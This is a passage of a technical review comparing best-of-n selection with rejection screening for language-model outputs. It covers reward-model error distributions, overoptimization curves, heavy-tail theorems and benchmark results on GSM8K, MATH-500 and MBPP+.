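Some systems combine the two methods. They draw a fixed batch, as best-of-n does, and return a random output from those that pass a cut-off. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the accuracy of this rule. Let s be the chance that a single draw passes, and a the chance that it is good and passes. With N draws,

accuracy = (a/s) · (1 − (1−s)^N)

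The first factor, a/s, is the share of good outputs among those that pass, and accuracy cannot exceed it, however many outputs are drawn. The second factor is the chance that at least one output passes, and Iyengar counts an empty result as a failure. A screen that redraws up to N times has the same accuracy, because the first output to pass is as good on average as any other that passes.

In the running example, a/s is 95.7%. With N = 1, the formula gives 88.2%, which is lower than the 90% the language model achieves with no screen, because the screen discards a few good outputs and there is no second draw to replace them. With N = 2, accuracy is already 95.1%.

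Iyengar finds the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, using a language model to estimate the probability that a patch is correct. With one attempt per problem, rejecting patches with an estimated probability below 0.5 reduced the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%. It was best not to screen with one attempt, to use a lenient cut-off with two, and to use a stricter one with four or more.

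Iyengar proves that if we return the top-scoring output, accuracy approaches the share of good outputs at the very top of the score range, rather than a/s, the share among all outputs above the cut-off. If quality never falls as scores rise, the share at the top is at least as high as a/s. Otherwise it may be lower, and only data can show whether it is.

On SWE-bench Verified, picking the top-scoring patch beat screening with the best of three fixed cut-offs (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) by 1.8 points with one attempt and by 4.4 points with 16. With one attempt there is nothing to pick from, so the 1.8 points come entirely from correct patches that the screen rejected. Part of the lead at 16 may also come from cases where the screen rejected every patch and returned nothing. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, because their screen tightens its cut-off as the budget grows and keeps drawing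 samples after a run of rejections.

Results on other benchmarks are mixed. Iyengar picked answers using the Weaver score, which combines several weak verifiers. On MATH-500, this method was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call. The two methods used different scorers, so these gaps may reflect the scorer more than the selection method.

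#### More checks instead of more draws

A developer could also spend the compute on checking each output several times and taking a majority vote. Iyengar shows that extra votes raise the ceiling only if they increase the acceptance rate of good outputs by a larger factor than that of bad ones.

On GPQA, going from one judge call to nine raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four draws and by 4.8 points with 64. It multiplied the acceptance rate of good answers by 1.07 and that of bad answers by 0.75. On MATH-500, the same change multiplied the acceptance rate of good answers by 1.026 and that of bad answers by 1.052, and accuracy barely changed. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly repeated the mistake.

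### A limit on how far selection may go

Besides using more compute, selection can move the returned outputs away from what the language model would normally write, and a developer may want to limit this. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) compares methods under such a limit. Selection multiplies each output's probability by some factor, and the average of this factor over the returned outputs must be at most β. A screen that accepts a share s of outputs multiplies the probability of each accepted output by 1/s, and it also needs 1/s draws on average. A screen that needs eight draws on average therefore requires a β of at least eight.

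They measure each method's shortfall, meaning how far its accuracy falls below that of the best possible policy within the limit. When the limit is loose, the shortfall of a screen is

(1−π) · (1 − πJ/s)

where J = T − F is Youden's index, the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal. In the running example J is 0.58 and the shortfall is 4.3 points, which agrees with the earlier calculation because the best possible policy makes no errors.

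Mukherjee and colleagues find three regimes as β increases. The shortfall grows while the limit is tight, because the ideal policy gains more from each increase than a method with an imperfect verifier can. In the middle range it may shrink, if the verifier is informative and passes fewer outputs than there are good ones. Once the limit is loose enough, the shortfall levels off. Their experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models followed this pattern.

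An ordinary screen breaks a tight limit, so they propose a version that sometimes accepts outputs the verifier has rejected. They conclude that rejection methods suit tight limits and best-of-n suits loose ones. However, their best-of-n picks at random among outputs that pass, as in Iyengar's first rule. With a perfect verifier and a loose limit, their formulas also give best-of-n exactly the same shortfall as their batched rejection sampling. The advantage of best-of-n under loose limits therefore seems to be simplicity rather than accuracy.

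### What the screen costs in practice

A screen draws outputs one after another, so delays can vary widely even when average compute is equal. A screen that averages 16 draws needs more than 16 draws 36% of the time and more than 70 about 1% of the time. If the language model can't produce a good answer to a prompt, the screen keeps drawing until it hits a cap or accepts a bad one.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, accept that drawing one output at a time saves the most generations, but argue that halving compute is rarely worth doubling the delay. As a compromise, they propose drawing outputs in at most two batches, with the second drawn only if the best score in the first is below a threshold. The threshold is lower when the first batch was slow to arrive. In simulations, this method matched the reward of best-of-n with a lower combined total of generations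 and delay.

The problem is minor for a light screen. In the running example, 92% of prompts need one draw, and only 0.6% need more than two.

The savings from stopping early also vary by task. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) describes a method that learns when to stop as the scores come in. The method matched best-of-n with 15–35% fewer generations on two datasets of everyday requests. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping at the first accepted program left 5–25% of the budget unused. Using that remainder on unsolved problems raised success by only 0.56 points on average, partly because none of the models tested could solve most of the problems.

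Finally, screening requires a cut-off, but the same raw score can mean different things for different prompts. The cut-off may also need resetting when the language model changes. Iyengar compared wrong answers from a large and a small Llama model on MATH-500. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models passed a higher share of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. When Iyengar instead set a separate cut-off for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true of only 9 of the 19 reward models, about as many as expected by chance.

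## How does the shape of the scoring error change the comparison?

Best-of-n does worse when very large errors are common, or when bad outputs get more erratic scores than good ones. Otherwise, it beats a light screen even at keeping out the worst outputs. The light screen's results vary much less with the shape of the errors, and it usually gives a small gain.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose that each score is the output's true quality plus an error. A very high score can then come from high quality or from a large error, and which is likelier depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Take outputs that are either right (quality 1) or wrong (quality 0), with errors that don't depend on quality. To reach a score of s, a right output needs an error of s − 1 and a wrong one needs an error of s. If p is the probability density of the error, then

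odds that an output scoring s is right = odds before selection × p(s−1) / p(s)

Gui and colleagues classify errors by what happens to this ratio as s grows.

With Gaussian (normal) errors, the ratio grows without limit as the score rises. If the standard deviation is 1, a score of 2 multiplies the odds by 4.5 and a score of 4 multiplies them by 33, because an error of 4 is much rarer than an error of 3. Best-of-n keeps improving towards the best quality available, but slowly, because the top score rises only with the square root of log n.

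The density of Laplace errors falls by the same factor with every extra point, so the ratio stops growing at e^(1/b), where b is the scale of the error, and best-of-n stops improving. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) uses one-sided errors with the same kind of upper tail. With unlimited samples, its best-of-n success rate ranges from 100% when the noise is tiny to the rate without selection when the noise is much larger than the signal.

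When errors are heavy-tailed, the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential. Student's t distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve but produces far more extreme values, especially with few degrees of freedom. An error of 101 is then almost as likely as an error of 100. The ratio of the two probabilities approaches 1 as errors grow, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. As n grows, best-of-n improves at first, then returns to the unselected average. For outputs that are right half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three and 22–24 with five. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these values.

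The fourth kind of error is largest for bad outputs. Even if every error is Gaussian, bad outputs' scores spread more widely, so as n grows they eventually make up most of the highest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n converges on whichever quality level has the largest error spread. If that is the worst level, picking the top-scoring output ends up worse than choosing at random. In simulations where the spread shrank as quality rose, best-of-n's output quality eventually began to fall as n grew in four of six settings. In one of those four, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

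The table below gives the share of outputs that are correct after selection when half are correct beforehand. The figures come from numerically integrating the best-of-n and screening formulas.

| Error | Screen, worst 10% rejected | Best-of-16 | Best-of-1000 | n without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 54% | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 53% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
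| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 53% | 72% | 58% | 50% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for right outputs and 1.4 for wrong ones | 55% | 66% | 37% | 0% |

The errors differ in overall size, so the useful comparisons are within each row. Best-of-16 beats the light screen in all four rows. With Student's t errors, best-of-n doesn't fall to the screen's 53% until n is in the tens of thousands, so heavy tails alone are a weak reason to prefer a light screen. The last row is a much stronger reason to worry about using a reward model to pick the best output.

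The screen can't do better than 56% in any row, because removing a tenth of the outputs leaves at best 50 right ones in every 90. It gets most of that possible gain in the Gaussian rows. It does less well with Laplace and Student's t errors, which are symmetric and give some right outputs very low scores. In both cases about 27% of the outputs it rejects are right, compared with 13% for the ordinary Gaussian error. With Student's t errors, a screen that removed only the lowest-scoring 0.1% would be close to useless, since about 43% of its rejects would be right. It wouldn't reduce accuracy, though, because they would still be slightly worse than average.

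A small amount of heavy-tailed error is enough to change the long-run result. Suppose nearly all errors are Gaussian, but one output in a thousand gets a heavy-tailed error unrelated to its quality. Gui and colleagues prove that the average quality of the outputs best-of-n selects still falls back to the unselected average as n grows, because almost all the most extreme scores come from that rare group. If the group is rarer, the decline starts at a larger n.

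### When picking is better at avoiding the worst

When scoring errors are Gaussian, picking the best-scoring output helps prevent very bad outputs as well as find excellent ones, and a light screen is not the natural tool for preventing very bad outputs.

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the scoring error is independent of quality and normal with a standard deviation of 1.73. Quality and score then have a correlation of 0.5, and the reward model ranks two random outputs correctly only two times in three. An output counts as terrible if its quality is more than two standard deviations below average.

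| Selection | Average draws | Terrible outputs | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.3% | 0 |
| Screen, worst 10% rejected | 1.11 | 1.4% | 0.10 |
| Best-of-2 | 2 | 0.85% | 0.28 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 0.07% | 0.88 |
| Screen, only the top 1/16 accepted | 16 | 0.035% | 0.98 |

The light screen catches about 46% of the terrible outputs. The rest had more favorable scoring errors and scored just high enough to pass, but they seldom score higher than 15 other outputs. Best-of-16 therefore lets through about a twentieth as many terrible outputs as the light screen, and even best-of-2 lets through fewer than the screen.

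Best-of-16 uses far more compute than the light screen. A strict screen with the same average number of draws as best-of-16 halves the rate again, as expected when higher scores always mean higher average quality. So the advantage here comes from selecting hard, whether by picking or by strict screening. A developer limited to 1.11 draws per answer can't select that hard, and for them the light screen is a good use of the extra tenth of a draw.

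Best-of-16 works well here even though the reward model misorders a third of all pairs, far too many for the worst-case guarantee to be useful. Its errors are large, but no larger for terrible outputs than for good ones.

### Competition between right and wrong answers

For questions with checkable answers, we can compare the scores of right and wrong answers directly, without the assumption about errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

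A second draw raises accuracy if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. As n grows large, accuracy depends on whether right or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail of scores. When both groups' scores are normally distributed, the effect of the second draw depends on which group has the higher average, and the long-run effect depends on which has the wider spread. There are therefore four phases, one for each combination of higher average and wider spread.

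| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Second draw | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Helps | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Hurts | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Helps | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Hurts | Falls towards 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins in the long run too. Yano and colleagues also describe a critical regime in which accuracy settles somewhere between 0% and 100%. They expect it to be very rare, since with normal scores it requires right and wrong answers to have identical score distributions. That reasoning doesn't carry over to other distributions, such as the Laplace and Student's t cases above, which both fall in this regime even though right answers score a full point higher on average.

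When right answers have the higher average and wrong answers the wider spread, there is a simple estimate of where the contest turns. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Setting this equal for the two groups gives

n* = exp( (difference of means)² / (2 × (difference of standard deviations)²) )

In the last row of the first table, right answers average a score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. These values give n* = exp(1/0.32), or about 23.

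Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order estimate of where the best wrong score catches up with the best right one, not the exact best n. The estimate is quite rough in this example. If half the answers are right before selection, accuracy peaks at about 67% with around seven draws. It falls to 65% at n = 23 and 56% at n = 100, then drops below the unselected 50% between 200 and 300 draws. In their simulations, n* agreed well with the observed peak, but a developer who relied on it here would draw about three times the best number of samples, though they would lose only about two points of accuracy.

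Screening these answers with a cut-off of −1 removes 24% of the wrong ones and only 2% of the right ones. If wrong answers had the same spread as right ones, the same cut-off would remove 16% of the wrong answers. The wide spread that ruins picking at large n therefore helps the screen, because it gives some wrong answers very low scores as well as giving others very high ones, and the screen removes those with low scores.

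Accuracy after this screen is 56%, with an average of 1.15 draws. Best-of-n does better than the screen from small n up to about n = 100, so the screen does better only against heavy picking. A strict screen has the same weakness as heavy picking, since only 39% of the answers that score above 4 are right.

The benefit of screening depends on whether right or wrong answers have the wider spread of scores. If we swap the two standard deviations, best-of-n accuracy rises towards 100%, but a very low cut-off removes a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. A cut-off of −3, for example, would remove 0.21% of right answers and 0.13% of wrong ones.

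### The heavy-tail theorem

In reinforcement learning, developers usually add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the trained model close to the original, hoping that this will stop it from exploiting the reward model's errors very much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when those errors are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original, even though its true quality is no better than the original's.

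The proof works by moving a little probability to outputs with enormous scores. If the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ when t is large, one output in a trillion scores above 10,000. A model that returned such outputs one time in a thousand would raise its average score by about 10 points or more. Its KL divergence from the original would be only 0.02 nats, about a fifth of the light screen's, because its behaviour is unchanged 99.9% of the time. As t increases, the model can return these outputs less often for the same gain in average score, and the divergence shrinks towards zero.

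Kwa and colleagues also consider a screen that returns a random output from those scoring above a cut-off. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality approaches the unselected average as the cut-off rises. If the error is independent and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without limit. A strict screen is therefore no safer than best-of-n when the error is heavy-tailed, but a light screen avoids the problem because its cut-off stays low.

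Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of the average. Those errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, so they are light-tailed, and they average zero at every quality level. Yet expected quality falls back to average as the cut-off rises, because the very highest scores go to mediocre outputs. A screen that rejects the lowest-scoring tenth would still catch every output more than about 2.3 standard deviations below average, because the reward model scores those outputs correctly.

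### Why best-of-n avoids the severest form

Kwa and colleagues' proof relies on making a very rare output far more likely, which best-of-n can't do with a realistic number of draws. It multiplies any output's probability by at most n, so it would need about a billion draws to return a one-in-a-trillion output one time in a thousand.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, make this precise for scores whose chance of exceeding t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants. A θ of 2 corresponds to Gaussian-like tails, 1 to exponential tails, and anything below 1 allows heavy tails. They prove that the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ). Going from 16 draws to 1,000 multiplies this bound by about 6 when θ = ½, compared with 1.6 for Gaussian tails. They conclude that best-of-n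 doesn't show the severe catastrophic behaviour that KL-penalised training can.

This is reassuring about the score but not about true quality. Gui and colleagues' result still applies when θ is below 1, so if the heavy tail comes from errors that don't depend on quality, true quality returns to the unselected average as n grows. The bound also doesn't cover tails that fall as a power of t, including Student's t and the 1/t³ example. Best-of-n avoids a sudden collapse at a tiny KL divergence. Quality can still decline gradually, but a developer who increases n in steps and checks true quality at each step has a chance to notice.

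### What is known about real errors

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the search found nothing like the enormous scores in the proof.

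*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues didn't fit a parametric model of the tail or check whether its estimated shape was stable. But later evidence mostly supports their findings. Zhang and colleagues note that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they had to create heavy-tailed rewards for some of their experiments. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the top 20% of a Skywork reward model's scores on competition mathematics problems closely fitted a Gaussian tail, although the rest of the distribution was skewed and had several peaks.

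All these measurements describe scores rather than the errors that the theorems concern. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't show whether errors are larger for bad outputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, because earlier experiments at OpenAI found that quality fell under strong optimization, which light-tailed errors independent of quality would not cause. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses "heavy tail" differently, to mean that many outputs score close to the maximum.

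Yano and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they separated the scores of right and wrong answers. They used six reward models and 10,000 answers to each mathematics or programming problem. In their summary of 18 combinations of reward model, problem set and answering model, right answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the wider spread of scores in 16. In a breakdown by problem, both were true in about 71% of cases, and these are the conditions under which accuracy should rise and then fall.

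Picking may fail on fewer than 71% of problems in practice, because the turning point may lie far beyond any realistic n. Average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 draws for the four reward models with detailed results. The classification also assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is often a poor fit. For one reward model, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for the scores of right answers on 47% of problems, compared with 81% for a skewed distribution.

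The skew matters because a wide spread in wrong answers' scores harms picking only if it extends upwards. On GSM8K, all six reward models gave wrong answers a longer tail of low scores than of high scores. Some of the extra spread was therefore at the bottom, where it helps screening and doesn't affect best-of-n. On MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B, a much weaker language model, four of the six gave wrong answers a longer tail of high scores. The same reward model may therefore suit picking with one language model and screening with another.

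Gui and colleagues checked the highest-scoring answers in public pools of 32 answers per prompt. In six of 65 combinations of reward model and task, a smaller share of the answers in the top eighth of scores was correct than in the pool as a whole. All six involved the same set of programming problems.

Developers who have labelled outputs can test for the shape of the error by plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong outputs that score above each level. If the errors don't depend on quality, a line that keeps getting steeper indicates Gaussian-like errors, a straight line indicates a plateau, and a line that flattens out indicates heavy tails. To detect errors that do depend on quality, developers would have to compare right and wrong outputs at the top of the score range. Neither check can rule out a defect too rare to appear in the labelled outputs.

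## How far has best-of-n been pushed before quality fell?

Published experiments differ widely in how many draws best-of-n could take before accuracy fell. In the worst cases, accuracy fell from the second draw onwards. In others, it peaked after a few hundred draws or had not fallen by the largest number tested. Most of the measured declines are a few percentage points, but some are severe.

### The early experiments at OpenAI

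Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K problems and used best-of-n to answer them. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained a verifier to predict these labels. At test time the language model wrote many solutions to each new problem, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With 100 solutions per problem, this helped about as much as making the language model 30 times larger.

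Cobbe and colleagues found that, with models of six billion parameters, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to 400, then began to fall. They suggested that a longer search is more likely to find a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Their verifier was probably prone to this error because its training labels gave full credit to flawed reasoning that reached the right answer. A small verifier also worked surprisingly well with a large language model, which they took as a sign that verifiers often relied on fairly coarse heuristics. The decline mattered little in practice, since 100 solutions already gave most of the benefit.

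Studying the same effect on ordinary requests requires judging the true quality of a huge number of outputs, which is too expensive to do with people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and defined true quality as its score. The gold model chose the better output in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model then wrote n outputs to each prompt, a smaller reward model picked one, and the gold model scored the pick.

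The gold score rose with n at first and later fell, while the smaller reward model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues called this overoptimization. They measured the strength of selection by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that a simple formula fitted the gold score's gain over no selection:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, which is about 6 nats of KL divergence. When they extended best-of-n to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new results well.

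### What the fitted curve implies

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, and its height there is α²/(4β). (By the formula, α/(2β) is the distance at which the gold score peaks, though one caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score itself.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence there is four times its value at the peak.

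In terms of n, the peak is very broad. Suppose it falls at n = 100. The formula then gives these shares of the peak gain:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 66% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 74% |
| 5.2 million | 14.5 | 0% |

If quality peaks at n = 100, a developer who drew 1,000 outputs would lose only 8% of the gain, though 900 of the draws would be wasted. Drawing just 16 would keep as much of the gain. There is much less room for error if the peak comes early. With a peak at n = 10, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 740.

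The best n is also very sensitive to the reward model. If a better reward model moved the peak 10% further out in d, a best n of 100 would rise to about 215. The best n for one reward model is therefore not a reliable estimate of the best n for another.

The formula can't hold for every n, because it predicts that quality will fall without limit as n grows. If quality has a lower limit, best-of-n must instead level off at the average quality of the highest-scoring outputs. The formula fits well over the range that Gao and colleagues measured, but they advise caution about extrapolating it to more capable systems.

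### Larger reward models and more data

As the reward models grew, β fell smoothly. With α unchanged, a smaller β makes the peak higher and later. More training data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but going through the same ones four times didn't.

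Output quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. The larger model gained less from selection because its outputs were better to begin with.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter reward model returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the pick was a sentence about tornadoes, and the gold score fell to −0.34. At n = 30,000, the pick was a description of a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, which most people presumably would not.

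That last preference points to the design's main weakness. The design measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, so it cannot detect errors that the two share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out the gap between the labels and what people want. Real quality could therefore start to fall earlier than their results show.

They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond some length that the data never reached. Independent Gaussian noise alone would only have slowed the rise in the gold score, so some errors must be of another kind.

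Khalaf and colleagues repeated this design with different models in 2025. Their language model, a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the gold model. The reward models that picked among the responses had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Khalaf and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among annotators, and left the labels clean in others.

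True reward rose and then fell in some of these runs, which confirms the pattern outside OpenAI. But the reward models were too small to show much about how soon a good modern one would fail. According to the paper, if a reward model disagrees with the gold model throughout, the best policy is not to select at all.

They also tested a case with a controlled error, generating 60,000 responses to one prompt and making the score equal to true quality except in the top few percent, where higher scores meant lower quality. With the top 5% affected, a softer selection rule obtained about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. At that point, best-of-n selects a response from the top 5%, where the scores are wrong, 92% of the time.

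### Recent tests on questions with checkable answers

When answers can be checked, researchers don't need a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran best-of-n as a baseline for a proposed remedy. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per question, and an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project picked one.

| Test set | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
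|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning problems) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, best-of-n with a large n cut accuracy by nine tenths. Accuracy also fell on GSM8K with two small reward models from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so the problem isn't limited to one old reward model.

Yu and colleagues show one failure on a question about how much more laundry one person does than another, where the right answer is 100 pounds. Of 1,000 responses, the one the reward model scored highest set out numbered steps, halved the wrong person's total and arrived at 50. It also ignored an instruction about how to present the final number. On another question, a short, correct solution ranked 976th out of 1,000. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from formatting, if the reward model favours long answers that the automatic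 marking can't read.

Gui and colleagues covered far more combinations, though with fewer draws. Their pools of 32 answers came from PPE, a public collection released in 2024, which has about 500 prompts for each of five tasks. The tasks cover mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs. Testing 13 reward models on every task gave the 65 combinations mentioned earlier. The six failures all involved MBPP+, the set of Python problems, and these are the losses:

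| Reward model | n with the highest accuracy | Points lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 |
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 |

The losses for InternLM2-1.8B and Skywork-Llama-8B are not statistically significant after Gui and colleagues correct for the number of combinations tested. Of the other four reward models, only Eurus-7B showed quality rising and then falling as n grew. For the other three, quality was highest with no selection. One of these three, Nemotron, has 340 billion parameters, so size did not prevent the loss.

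In most of these cases, the reward model ranked outputs poorly throughout, not just at the very top. On MBPP+, the six reward models ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly, so they could barely tell right programs from wrong ones at any score level. Using the same scores to reject only the lowest-scoring tenth might also have done harm, but if a share μ of programs is right, this can lower accuracy by at most (1 − μ)/9, which is 4.4 points when 60% are right. Best-of-32 with InternLM2-7B lowered accuracy by about four times that much.

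The wrong programs with the highest scores looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to run without syntax errors, define the requested function and include documentation, but less likely to include worked examples or checks. Gui and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the high scores.

### A decline that depended on the input format

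Gui and colleagues also tested larger n on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, as they normally would, none of the eight combinations of reward model and dataset showed a statistically supported decline.

When the reward models then scored the answer alone, the best n on MATH-500 for one of them, Tulu-3 8B, dropped from 64 to 4. Accuracy at n = 256 was 6.0 points below its peak (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The answers were the same as before, so the drop in the best n came entirely from the change in scoring.

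Much of the drop in accuracy in the answer-only test seems to have come from the unusual format, which put the answer in place of the user's message, rather than from the missing question. When Gui and colleagues kept the normal conversation format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", accuracy peaked at n = 96 and then fell by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points. When they paired each answer with the wrong question, accuracy peaked at n = 16 and then fell by 1.0 point, which was also insignificant.

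The highest-scoring answers in the failed test were shorter than the rest and less likely to state a final answer in the expected form. Reward models usually favour longer answers, so a developer who guarded only against excess length would have missed this problem.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

Screening can also reach a point where drawing more outputs does harm. Stroebl and colleagues studied programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP, whose unit tests check each program on a few inputs. The system drew programs until one passed these tests, then checked whether it was correct using the many hidden tests in extended versions of both sets. One wrongly accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It converted decimals to whole numbers, but the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers, so it passed.

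For any one problem, redrawing doesn't change the share of passing programs that are wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling. Weaker language models had lower ceilings because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. Some couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited redraws.

Extra draws become harmful, rather than merely useless, when a wrong program is worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues counted a right program as a gain of 1, no passing program as 0, and a wrong program that passed as a loss of between 0 and 8. With a loss of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four language models they compared. If the loss is high enough, it is best not to attempt the problems at all.

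This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Easy ones get a passing program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. In an invented example, 80 of 100 problems are easy, and each attempt at them is right half the time and otherwise fails the tests. The other 20 are hard, and each attempt at them has a 10% chance of passing while wrong and is never right. A wrong program carries a penalty of 4.

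| Most attempts allowed | Right programs | Wrong programs accepted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 3 | 70 | 5.4 | 48 |
| 5 | 77.5 | 8.2 | 45 |
| 20 | 80 | 17.6 | 10 |

Three attempts are best here. Quality declines beyond that because sampling continues after failed attempts. The tests are equally strict throughout, so this isn't overoptimization in the sense of Gao's experiments. The actual decline was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

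*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) later derived the same ceiling for best-of-n with a reward model that only passes or fails each output. Finer grades can raise the ceiling, as they did for model B in the earlier example, but the six failures on MBPP+ show that top-scoring programs can also be worse than average.

Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests in their experiments and assumed that these never reject a correct program. Tests written by a language model may also produce false rejections, a case they left open.

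### Why one result doesn't carry over to another system

Whether a reward model fails can depend on which language model writes the outputs. On MBPP+, the programs that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13.0 points better than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points worse than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. Accuracy fell 1.1 points from its peak with Llama and 17.8 points with Claude. The other five failing reward models also did well with some language models and badly with others.

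The two 2026 studies reached different results with the same reward model, the one-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, probably because different language models wrote the answers. Yu and colleagues found that performance on GSM8K declined when Llama-3.2-3B wrote them. Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B and measured a fall of only 0.7 points between n = 12 and n = 256, which could easily be chance. The studies also differ in their largest n and other settings, so the language model may not be the whole explanation. Gao's two language models peaked at nearly the same point, but they came from one family and had the same fine-tuning data, so they are a weak test of how far results transfer between language models.

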